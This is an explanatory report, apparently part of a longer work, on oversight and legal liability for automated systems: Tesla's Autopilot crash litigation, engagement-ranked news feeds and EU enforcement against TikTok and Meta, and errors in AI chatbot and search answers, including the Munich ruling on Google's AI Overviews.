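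Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla had also told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Tesla maintains that Judge Bloom found no bad faith before the trial, but in October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

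Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla's appeal, lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also filed a brief on Tesla's side.

Even if the finding of fault stands, Tesla may owe less. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation. Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million in compensation, which permits up to $387 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the cap should be based only on Tesla's share of the compensation, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million and the total to about $170 million. The brief also argues that the US Constitution may allow punitive damages no larger than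 that share, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

Tesla's supporters also want the punitive damages eliminated. They rely on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on what the Chamber calls nearly identical facts.

### Cars that run red lights

McGee's car was not designed to stop at red lights or stop signs, but FSD is supposed to, so its drivers have a reason to wait and see whether it will. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Condon and Ott (2025) reported 58 incidents, with nearly two dozen injuries, in *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes*. By December the count had risen to 80, based on 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media.

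The reports do not show how often FSD runs a red light per million miles, or whether human drivers do it more.

As part of its investigation, NHTSA is asking whether the drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. By a rough calculation, a car traveling at 45 mph needs about 220 feet to stop gently at a red light and about 100 feet to stop hard. A driver who trusts the car to brake gently will not see that anything is wrong until it passes the 220-foot mark. The driver then has 1.8 seconds to start braking hard, less than the 2.5 seconds that road designers allow for drivers to react. Drivers can avoid the problem by braking early at every light, but then they get little benefit from the software.

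In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining how FSD performs in fog, glare and other conditions that reduce what the cameras can see. The agency worries that FSD does not reliably detect the reduced visibility or warn the driver, according to Transport Topics. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a step that can lead to a recall. The investigation then covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. A third investigation concerns how Tesla reports crashes, according to Electrek.

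### Marketing to people who may struggle to supervise

The California DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers about what its software could do, and found that the company had violated state law. After the accusation, Tesla added "Supervised" to the name of Full Self-Driving (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). Tesla buyers are pursuing similar complaints in a class action. Tesla has asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decertify the class, arguing that there is no proof that every buyer saw the statement in question (Law360, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

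A newer dispute concerns older drivers. In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman in San Diego who uses FSD to run errands and visit her family. Musk has said the technology makes travel safer for older people, but Tesla cautions on its support page that FSD cannot replace an attentive driver.

Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the people who would benefit most from these systems are often the least able to supervise them. Someone with slow reactions or poor eyesight is poorly suited to supervise software that may need correcting within two seconds. University of Iowa researchers found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. NHTSA is investigating how FSD behaves at traffic signals.

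Tesla's side has some merit, because many older people will drive whether or not they have FSD, and a car that usually stops at red lights may make them safer than they would be on their own. Others would have to depend on relatives for every trip if they gave up driving. But this defence depends on the software being good enough to make up for a weak supervisor, and Tesla does not claim that it is.

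### Does driver assistance prevent crashes?

In its quarterly safety reports for 2025, Tesla counted one crash for every 6 to 7.5 million miles driven with Autopilot in use. The company compared this with a national average of about one per 700,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Autopilot makes driving around nine or ten times safer.

The comparison between Autopilot's crash rate and the national rate is badly flawed. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Teslas are also newer than the average car. Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national figure comes from police reports, which include many milder collisions.

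Even a fair comparison would measure the software and the driver together, so it couldn't show how the software would perform with a less attentive driver.

Comparing similar cars with and without the feature is more informative. In 2024 IIHS did this for BMW and Nissan models and found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The institute has found much larger benefits from automatic emergency braking, which roughly halves the rate at which cars rear-end others. Emergency braking leaves the person driving and activates only when a collision is close. The BMW and Nissan results may not apply to FSD, which does much more of the driving, and Tesla has not released the data outsiders would need to run the same comparison.

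### The driver's promise and the maker's design

Each time a driver switches on Autosteer, the car displays an instruction to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Tesla essentially argues that a driver who accepts those terms and then looks away is to blame for what follows. The Chamber also warns that a carmaker could reduce its legal risk by offering no driver assistance at all, because the plaintiffs claimed only that cars with Autopilot need cameras and geographic limits, not that every car does.

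That warning would be more convincing if steering assistance clearly saved lives. The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger, and a carmaker could keep emergency braking while removing Autosteer.

Tesla's argument about causation is stronger. People reach for phones in ordinary cars too, and other drivers have run the same stop sign on Card Sound Road without Autopilot. Cummings conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have put his phone down in a different car. But someone who looks at the floor of an ordinary car at 62 mph will soon drift out of the lane, and most drivers know it. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane, so it probably makes longer glances more tempting.

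The case against Tesla also concerns what the company knew. After investigating an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers limit such systems to suitable roads and find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla did not respond. By the time of the Key Largo crash, its system had logged McGee's 23 strikeouts. With that information, Tesla could easily have locked him out of Autopilot for a week.

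The jury's split seems reasonable on these facts. McGee was responsible for breaking his promise to watch, and he bore most of the blame. But Tesla could foresee that some drivers would break that promise, and it had cheap ways to make that less likely.

Blame may be divided differently in other crashes. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said that Autopilot was on, and the victim's family sued both the driver and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). McGee never pressed the accelerator more than a fifth of the way, and Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged. A better attention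 check might have stopped McGee from using Autopilot that day, but it is hard to see how one would have helped in Katy.

Juries seldom decide such cases, because Tesla usually settles. In September 2026 it settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died when his Model S hit a parked fire engine in California with Autopilot engaged. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. Legislators may instead decide how far companies are liable. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again next session.

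## Feeds that choose which news people see

Someone reading a news feed can't see the stories the recommender system left out, so its choices are harder to check than those of a self-steering car, whose driver can see it start to drift. The system also fills each feed separately, so two neighbours who open the same app at the same moment may see entirely different news.

According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 54% of people across 48 markets get news from social media and video networks, compared with 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. This was the first year the platforms led.

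The platforms took the lead mainly because fewer people now get news elsewhere. Since 2020, the share of people who get news from television has fallen by 13 percentage points and the share who use news websites and apps has fallen by 12, while the platforms' share has stayed fairly stable. People also depend on the platforms more. They are the main source of news for 30% of people, up from 22% five years ago, and the only source for 12%. Facebook is the most widely used for news, at 43%, followed by YouTube at 34%, Instagram at 26% and TikTok at 20%. AI chatbots are still a minor source, at 10%.

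Much of the news on social media still comes from established newsrooms, and users choose many of the accounts they follow. But when a newspaper posts a story to a million followers, the recommender system determines how many of them see it.

### How software ranks a story

Companies' systems differ in detail, but most feeds that rank by engagement work roughly like this:

1. The software gathers candidates. These include recent posts from accounts the user follows and, on many platforms, posts from strangers.
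2. It predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of response, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included replying, reposting, watching a video and lingering on a post for at least two minutes.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that reflects how much the company values that response.
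4. It adds up the results to give each post a score.
5. It sorts the posts by score and puts the highest at the top.

If p is the probability of a response and w is its weight, then

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Suppose that a feed has two candidates for the top position. One explains a city's new budget, and the other reports a quarrel between two politicians. The software makes these predictions for a particular user:

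| Response | Budget story | Quarrel story | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it | 10% | 8% | 1 |
| Replies | 1% | 6% | 2 |
| Lingers for two minutes | 20% | 8% | 2 |

The budget story wins:

budget: (1 × 0.10) + (2 × 0.01) + (2 × 0.20) = 0.52

quarrel: (1 × 0.08) + (2 × 0.06) + (2 × 0.08) = 0.36

Now suppose the company wants more conversation and raises the weight on replies from 2 to 10. The budget story's score rises to 0.60, but the quarrel's rises to 0.84. The order reverses once the weight passes 5.2. The stories and the software's predictions about the user have not changed.

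The user's behaviour then feeds back into the predictions. Someone who lingers on the quarrel will probably see more quarrels, whether they lingered out of pleasure, worry or disgust. A system that records only the two minutes cannot easily distinguish these reactions.

### What people still decide

Platform employees choose the objective, such as more time in the app or more replies. They also set the ranking weights, write the rules on which posts to ban, and handle appeals over removed posts. They do not choose which news stories a given user sees.

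Platform companies can still change the news that many people see at once. In 2025 Meta announced that it would show more news on Facebook. A year later, use of Facebook for news had risen after several years of decline, and the Reuters Institute thinks Meta's policy probably contributed to the higher figures for social media.

Users have some control too. They can follow or mute accounts, press a "not interested" button or, on some platforms, switch to a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow. But a user can only react to what the software has already selected, so pressing "not interested" on the quarrel does not reveal the budget story.

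Mistakes are also hard to define for a feed. A driverless taxi that enters a construction zone has clearly made one, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a story about a quarrel should appear above one about a budget. Reviewers can calculate error rates for benefit claims or medical scans, but they cannot do so for a feed until somebody decides what the feed is for. In practice, most oversight is an audit of outcomes, in which researchers or regulators compare large numbers of posts and look for patterns.

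### Experiments on Twitter and X

To evaluate Twitter's ranking software, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the software had picked for each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

The tweets the software picked were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average tweet it picked was angrier than about two-thirds of the chronological ones. Its picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

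Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the software selected. But Twitter had found in its own experiments that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent is a poor measure of what people say they want.

The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each participant said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the participant's existing views.

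That study measured people's reactions to individual tweets right after they read them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They also recorded which feed each person had used before, so they could separate the effect of switching the ranking on from that of switching it off.

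| Outcome | Change when ranking is switched on (percentage points) | Change when ranking is switched off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finding the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Holding a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

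Switching the ranking on led to statistically significant changes in all four measures, while switching it off led to none. About 3,800 people started on the ranked feed and could have it switched off, compared with about 1,200 who started on the chronological one, so a small sample does not explain the lack of effect.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the cause is whom people follow. The ranked feed showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users began following them. These users will still see the activists' posts if they later switch to a chronological feed. In the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher among those who had switched to the ranked feed.

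The ranking also changed how much journalism people saw. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in chronological feeds but 11.3% in ranked ones. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, although liberal posts were more common in both feeds.

The political effects were modest and seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. The researchers also had to rely largely on participants to report whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. About 85% said they had, always or most of the time.

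### Why the experiments disagree

In an earlier and larger study, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, this changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

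That result contradicts the one from X less than it seems to. The Meta study only switched ranking off, and switching it off on X had no political effect either. If ranking has its effect early, by influencing whom people follow, an experiment that starts years later will not detect it.

The studies also measured different things. On X, neither ranking nor its removal affected party loyalty or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. These attitudes are deep-rooted and may barely change in seven weeks, whereas opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader can change more easily.

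In another experiment on X, independent researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's ranked feeds. This did influence affective polarisation, or how people feel about the parties. Switching to a chronological feed is less targeted, because it replaces everything at once and can bring in hostile posts from accounts the user already follows.

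Other explanations are harder to test. Only 24% of participants had chosen X's chronological feed, and they may have been more open to persuasion in ways the researchers could not measure. Platforms also differ, and their owners can alter the ranking at any time. Elon Musk had owned X for less than a year when the experiment took place, but his ownership cannot be the full explanation, because an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

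The evidence that ranking changes what people see is strong, but the evidence that it changes what they believe is weaker and comes mainly from one platform in one summer. Most users already have ranking switched on, and letting them switch it off may do little to reverse the influence it has already had. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing a remedy.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

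One of the EU's remedies is exactly such a switch. Under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the strictest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms have several obligations that affect feeds:

- They must assess every year how their design, including their recommender systems, contributes to risks such as harm to elections, public debate or children's wellbeing. They must then take effective steps to reduce those risks.
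- They must pay an outside auditor to check each year whether they have met their obligations.
- They must offer at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling, which means predicting a person's interests or behaviour from their personal data.
- They must give reasons when they remove or demote a user's post for breaking the law or their own rules, and let the user complain. Qualified staff must supervise the response, so a platform cannot leave complaints entirely to software.

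The right to complain covers only a small part of what a recommender system does. A newspaper can challenge a platform that demotes its budget story for supposedly breaking a rule, but it has no similar right if the story ranks low because the software predicted few replies. Readers are in an even weaker position because they usually do not know that the story existed.

Risk assessments cover the ranking itself, but the platform conducts them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok assessed the risk of repeatedly showing people similar videos on a distressing subject. In its 2025 report, TikTok accepted that this repetition could harm users even when every video followed its rules. It rated the risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

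Those ratings are hard to interpret. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes excessive use, dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. It disclosed little about what people see after watching a first video on a sensitive subject, or how often similar videos follow.

TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to break up runs of similar videos. The company did not disclose how much repetition it allows. As evidence that the risk had fallen, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. That number does not measure whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits.

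### The finding against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its own conclusions about these "rabbit holes" in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for children and vulnerable adults. It provisionally concluded that TikTok had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough to reduce it.

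Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said they had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such clip may be harmless, but the officials were worried about hundreds or thousands in a row.

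The investigators did not need the exact algorithm, because an auditor can observe how a feed responds to a user's behaviour without reading its code. They found that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission is keeping its specific test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, but the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how sound the methods are.

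TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual revenue.

Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, as Milli and colleagues note. This suggests that many were looking for such material, and it gives some reason for caution about the once common belief that recommendations led viewers step by step to political extremes, and about rabbit holes in general. This defence is weaker for TikTok, where the feed picks the next video itself and a teenager who pauses on one clip about weight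 loss may be shown many more without asking for them.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, to give more weight to preferences that users state, and to make its controls easier to reach. The first demand means setting one weight in the ranking formula to zero, which may not be enough to make a feed calmer. If the company in the earlier example returned the weight on replies to 2 and ignored lingering, the quarrel would outrank the budget story by 0.20 to 0.12, because the budget story's main advantage was the time people spent reading it. Much therefore depends on the second demand and on whether enough users state their preferences.

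The case concerns mental health, not news, but officials see it as a challenge to engagement-based ranking in general. They told Martin that, to their knowledge, it was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. It also inspired part of the proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026. The act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

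### Other EU cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission had already accused TikTok of addictive design in February 2026, citing features such as endless scrolling, videos that play automatically and personalised recommendations. TikTok called the accusations "categorically false" and promised to fight them, according to the German broadcaster DW.

On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Meta, Euronews reported that day in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the Instagram and Facebook features at issue as endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations. Meta must change key features or risk a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design*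 (2026).

Such cases can end without a fine. In December 2025, the Commission closed the advertising part of its TikTok investigation after the company made binding commitments, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. Cases can also be slow. Officials spent two and a half years developing their methods for the rabbit-hole case, during which TikTok could have changed its ranking many times.

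### Liability in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act, so people who believe a feed has harmed them generally have to sue. Their main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. A person defamed by a letter printed in a newspaper can sue the newspaper, but if a user posts the same letter on Facebook, the defamed person can usually sue only the user.

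Ranking complicates this because the user writes the post but the platform puts it at the top of someone's feed. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 also protects a platform's recommendations. The Supreme Court left the question open in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023).

A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court considered state laws that restricted how platforms moderate content. The majority wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be expression that the First Amendment protects. This helped the platforms against state regulators, but it also let plaintiffs argue that if a ranked feed is the platform's own speech, Section 230 should not cover it, because the feed is not information that somebody else provided.

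A federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted that argument in August 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*. A ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a "blackout challenge", and her mother sued because TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and allowed claims based on it to proceed. Even without the protection of Section 230, a platform is liable only if the plaintiff proves that it acted wrongfully and caused the harm, and the platform can still invoke the First Amendment.

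The Supreme Court left open whether a feed counts as expression if it responds only to users' behaviour. Real feeds are hard to classify this way. In the budget example, the predictions come from the user's past behaviour, but the company decides whether to value a reply at 2 or 10.

Other plaintiffs avoid the question by suing over design, as the families in the Key Largo crash did. They argue that endless scrolling, automatic playback and similar features are harmful whatever the videos contain. TikTok recently settled a case in Alabama, though EU officials told Martin that the settlement does not address the recommendation system as thoroughly as their own case does.

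Evidence about how a company tested its safeguards could matter a great deal in such lawsuits. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported, he was in a control group, about 10% of users, that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. In August 2026, US senators demanded an explanation. Control groups are a standard way to test whether a safeguard works, and this one should have given TikTok much better evidence than the removal figures in its European risk report. But it also left some users without a protection that the company had already built.

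These claims all involve serious injuries to young people. Someone whose complaint is about the news itself has much less basis for a claim. On X, ranking more than halved the share of posts from news organisations, but it is hard to see what a reader could sue for.

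## Chatbots and search engines that answer questions

Chatbots and AI search engines select information, as a news feed does, but they also write the text that people read. Someone who types a company's name and the word "scam" into an ordinary search engine gets a list of pages and has to decide which to open, which to believe and what to conclude from them. An AI system makes those decisions in a few seconds and presents the result in a few paragraphs.

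A reader who relies on a chatbot or search engine for an answer lets it decide which sources count, what they say and what to leave out. Omissions are the hardest to detect. A false sentence may look odd, but a reader cannot tell from the answer alone that it dropped a source's caveat.

People don't always choose to hand a question to an AI system. They have to open ChatGPT to use it, but Google puts AI Overviews, which summarise search results, above the ordinary links.

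### How software produces an answer

Systems that search the web before they answer generally search for pages, select passages, write the text and then attach citations. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich decided a case that shows how an answer can go wrong during this process (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned AI Overviews about a Munich publisher of books and magazines.

The software first turns the question into one or more searches. In the Munich case, Google also influenced the question by suggesting that users add *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", when they typed the publisher's name into the search box. A search for a company's name plus "scam" will favour pages about scams. Searches can also return outdated sources, or miss the best source because many broadcasters try to block AI assistants from their sites. An article from the first morning after a major earthquake,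 for example, may give a small fraction of the eventual death toll.

The software then selects the passages that seem most relevant. A passage can closely match the wording of a question but concern a different company. Google's overview cited a law firm's warning that was about another business and did not mention the publisher. Satire causes similar problems. In one test in BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), Google's chatbot Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and it presented a comic segment from French public radio as evidence.

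Next, a language model writes the answer a word or part of a word at a time, picking what is likely to follow given the question, the selected passages and the patterns it learned in training. Developers try to make models stick to the passages, but a model can still depart from them. The overview about the publisher began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to the other business, a connection that appeared in none of the cited pages. Engineers call such invented claims hallucinations.

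Outdated facts can enter at this step too. A model whose training ended before Pope Francis died in April 2025 may name Francis as the current pope unless the search supplies a newer article.

Finally, the software attaches links to parts of the text. A link shows only that the software associated a page with a sentence. The law firm's article was the first source listed for the claims about the publisher. Gemini's answer about Musk linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information in the answer.

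Small error rates add up in a long answer. Suppose that an answer contains ten factual claims, that each has a 98% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one answer in five would then contain at least one false claim. In practice, one bad source often causes several false claims in the same answer, so the errors are concentrated in fewer answers.

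### The reader as the only check

Nobody at Google or OpenAI reads an AI answer before the user does, whereas editors usually read a newspaper article before it is published. The user is therefore usually the only person who checks the answer. The user's check resembles prior approval, because a false answer typically does no harm until somebody believes it. But no organisation has appointed or trained the user to check answers, and the user probably asked the question because they did not know the answer.

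The Reuters Institute's survey chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people call AI their main source. Use is highest in the youngest age group, at 17%, and lowest in the oldest, at 5%.

Across 27 countries, 4% of people said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% figure is easy to misread. It is a share of everyone in the survey, and only 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news at all. Among those who do, the share who regularly click through is therefore about

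4 ÷ 9 ≈ 44%

Because both numbers are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. That is much better than 4%, but about half of users still do not regularly open a source. The figure also relies on self-reports, and people may overstate how often they open sources.

Those who do click are more likely than users of search or social media to want to verify the news or find out about its source. But a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, so they delegate part of the checking too.

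The institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Separate BBC research found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

Readers are also often poorly placed to catch a mistake, because many false answers hurt somebody else. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* describes how Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor, noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said Google searches had led them to believe the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices, but the state had never sued it. The customers had no particular reason to doubt the answer, and the company could not correct it without having seen it.

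### How often answers about news are wrong

The question about Musk was part of one of the largest international tests of AI answers about news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They chose questions that people had really asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and did not try to trick the software.

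Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked for factual errors, altered quotations, unsupported sources, opinion presented as fact, opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster, and missing context. A factual problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems, such as giving no direct sources, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies, including wrong quotations, affected 20%. The 45% figure is often misread as the share of answers that were false.

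The study's counts for each assistant show how different these faults can be:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual errors | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini looks by far the worst overall, although it had the fewest answers with significant factual errors. Its weakness was its sources, which readers could rarely use to confirm its correct claims. Without Gemini, the overall figure would fall from 45% to about 34%.

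Bad sourcing still matters because following the sources is the only way readers can check an answer. If a link leads to nothing relevant, they cannot tell whether the answer is false or just badly referenced. By the study's counts, there were also significant problems with the quotations in about 12% of the answers that contained direct quotes.

The assistants did best on simple, stable facts. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% for the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar and 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A person who tests a chatbot on facts they already know will probably overestimate how well it handles a developing story.

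The study has several limits. The broadcasters compete with AI companies for readers and are campaigning for more control over how those companies use their journalism, so they have an interest in the result. Each prompt included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would add and which may have created extra opportunities for misattribution. Nobody graded newspaper articles by the same rules, so the figures cannot show how much worse the assistants were than human journalists. The study also left out Google's AI Overviews, because Google often did not show them for news questions.

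The study also tested software that changes quickly. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. ChatGPT was running the GPT-4o model during the test and had moved to GPT-5 by October. AI companies have released much stronger models since, so the 45% figure is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in late 2026.

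Less encouragingly, the assistants in the study declined to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first study. Some of the extra answers were presumably good, but a chatbot that almost never declines gives readers little warning when it doesn't know the answer.

### When a company's own chatbot is wrong

Liability is simplest when a business uses a chatbot to explain its own terms. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flying to a grandmother's funeral. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to another page on the site that explained this.

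Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not responsible for the information the chatbot gave. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to think one part was more reliable than another. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

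The sum was small, but the tribunal rejected a defence that AI companies also use, which is that users can check the answer themselves. Moffatt could have discovered the mistake by following the link, but the tribunal did not expect a customer to do so.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Responsibility is less obvious when a search engine's answer draws on other people's websites. German courts had generally treated search engines as intermediaries, which have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious legal violation. Google wanted the Munich court to treat AI Overviews the same way, since they display and link to third-party information.

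The court held instead that the overviews were Google's own statements, for several reasons:

- Google's system had summarised the material in its own words, arranged it under its own headings and added advice on what readers should do.
- The most damaging claims did not appear in the linked pages, so the publisher could not have sued those websites for them.
- Google could compare each overview with the pages it drew on, without needing to contact their owners.
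- People can use the internet without AI summaries, whereas they could hardly use it without search results.

As Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observes, the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was not.

Google's lawyers also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that people who make a claim remain responsible for it even if others could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if users really had to check every link.

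The publisher's attempts to complain show how weak an appeal can be as a form of oversight. Its lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form. They submitted the form, but on 10 February a search still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The text eventually changed, and later versions warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the other business.

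Even after that correction, the court issued an interim injunction against most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that removing one answer is not enough because the system may generate something similar later.

Google said it would appeal the German ruling and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026). The ruling was not yet final when DW reported it.

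A Berlin court reached a different result four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews used its trademarks to direct shoppers to cheaper imitations. The judges found that the overviews largely repeated the ordinary search results and supported each statement with a link, so users would see them as a search format, not as Google's advertising. The two decisions concern different areas of law, and SKW Schwarz considers them compatible. Together, they suggest that a company's legal risk rises as its summaries depart from their sources.

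### American defamation cases

Legal scholars in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) argue that Section 230, which shields American platforms from liability for their users' posts, does not protect AI-generated content. Plaintiffs still have to prove defamation, and public figures must also show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

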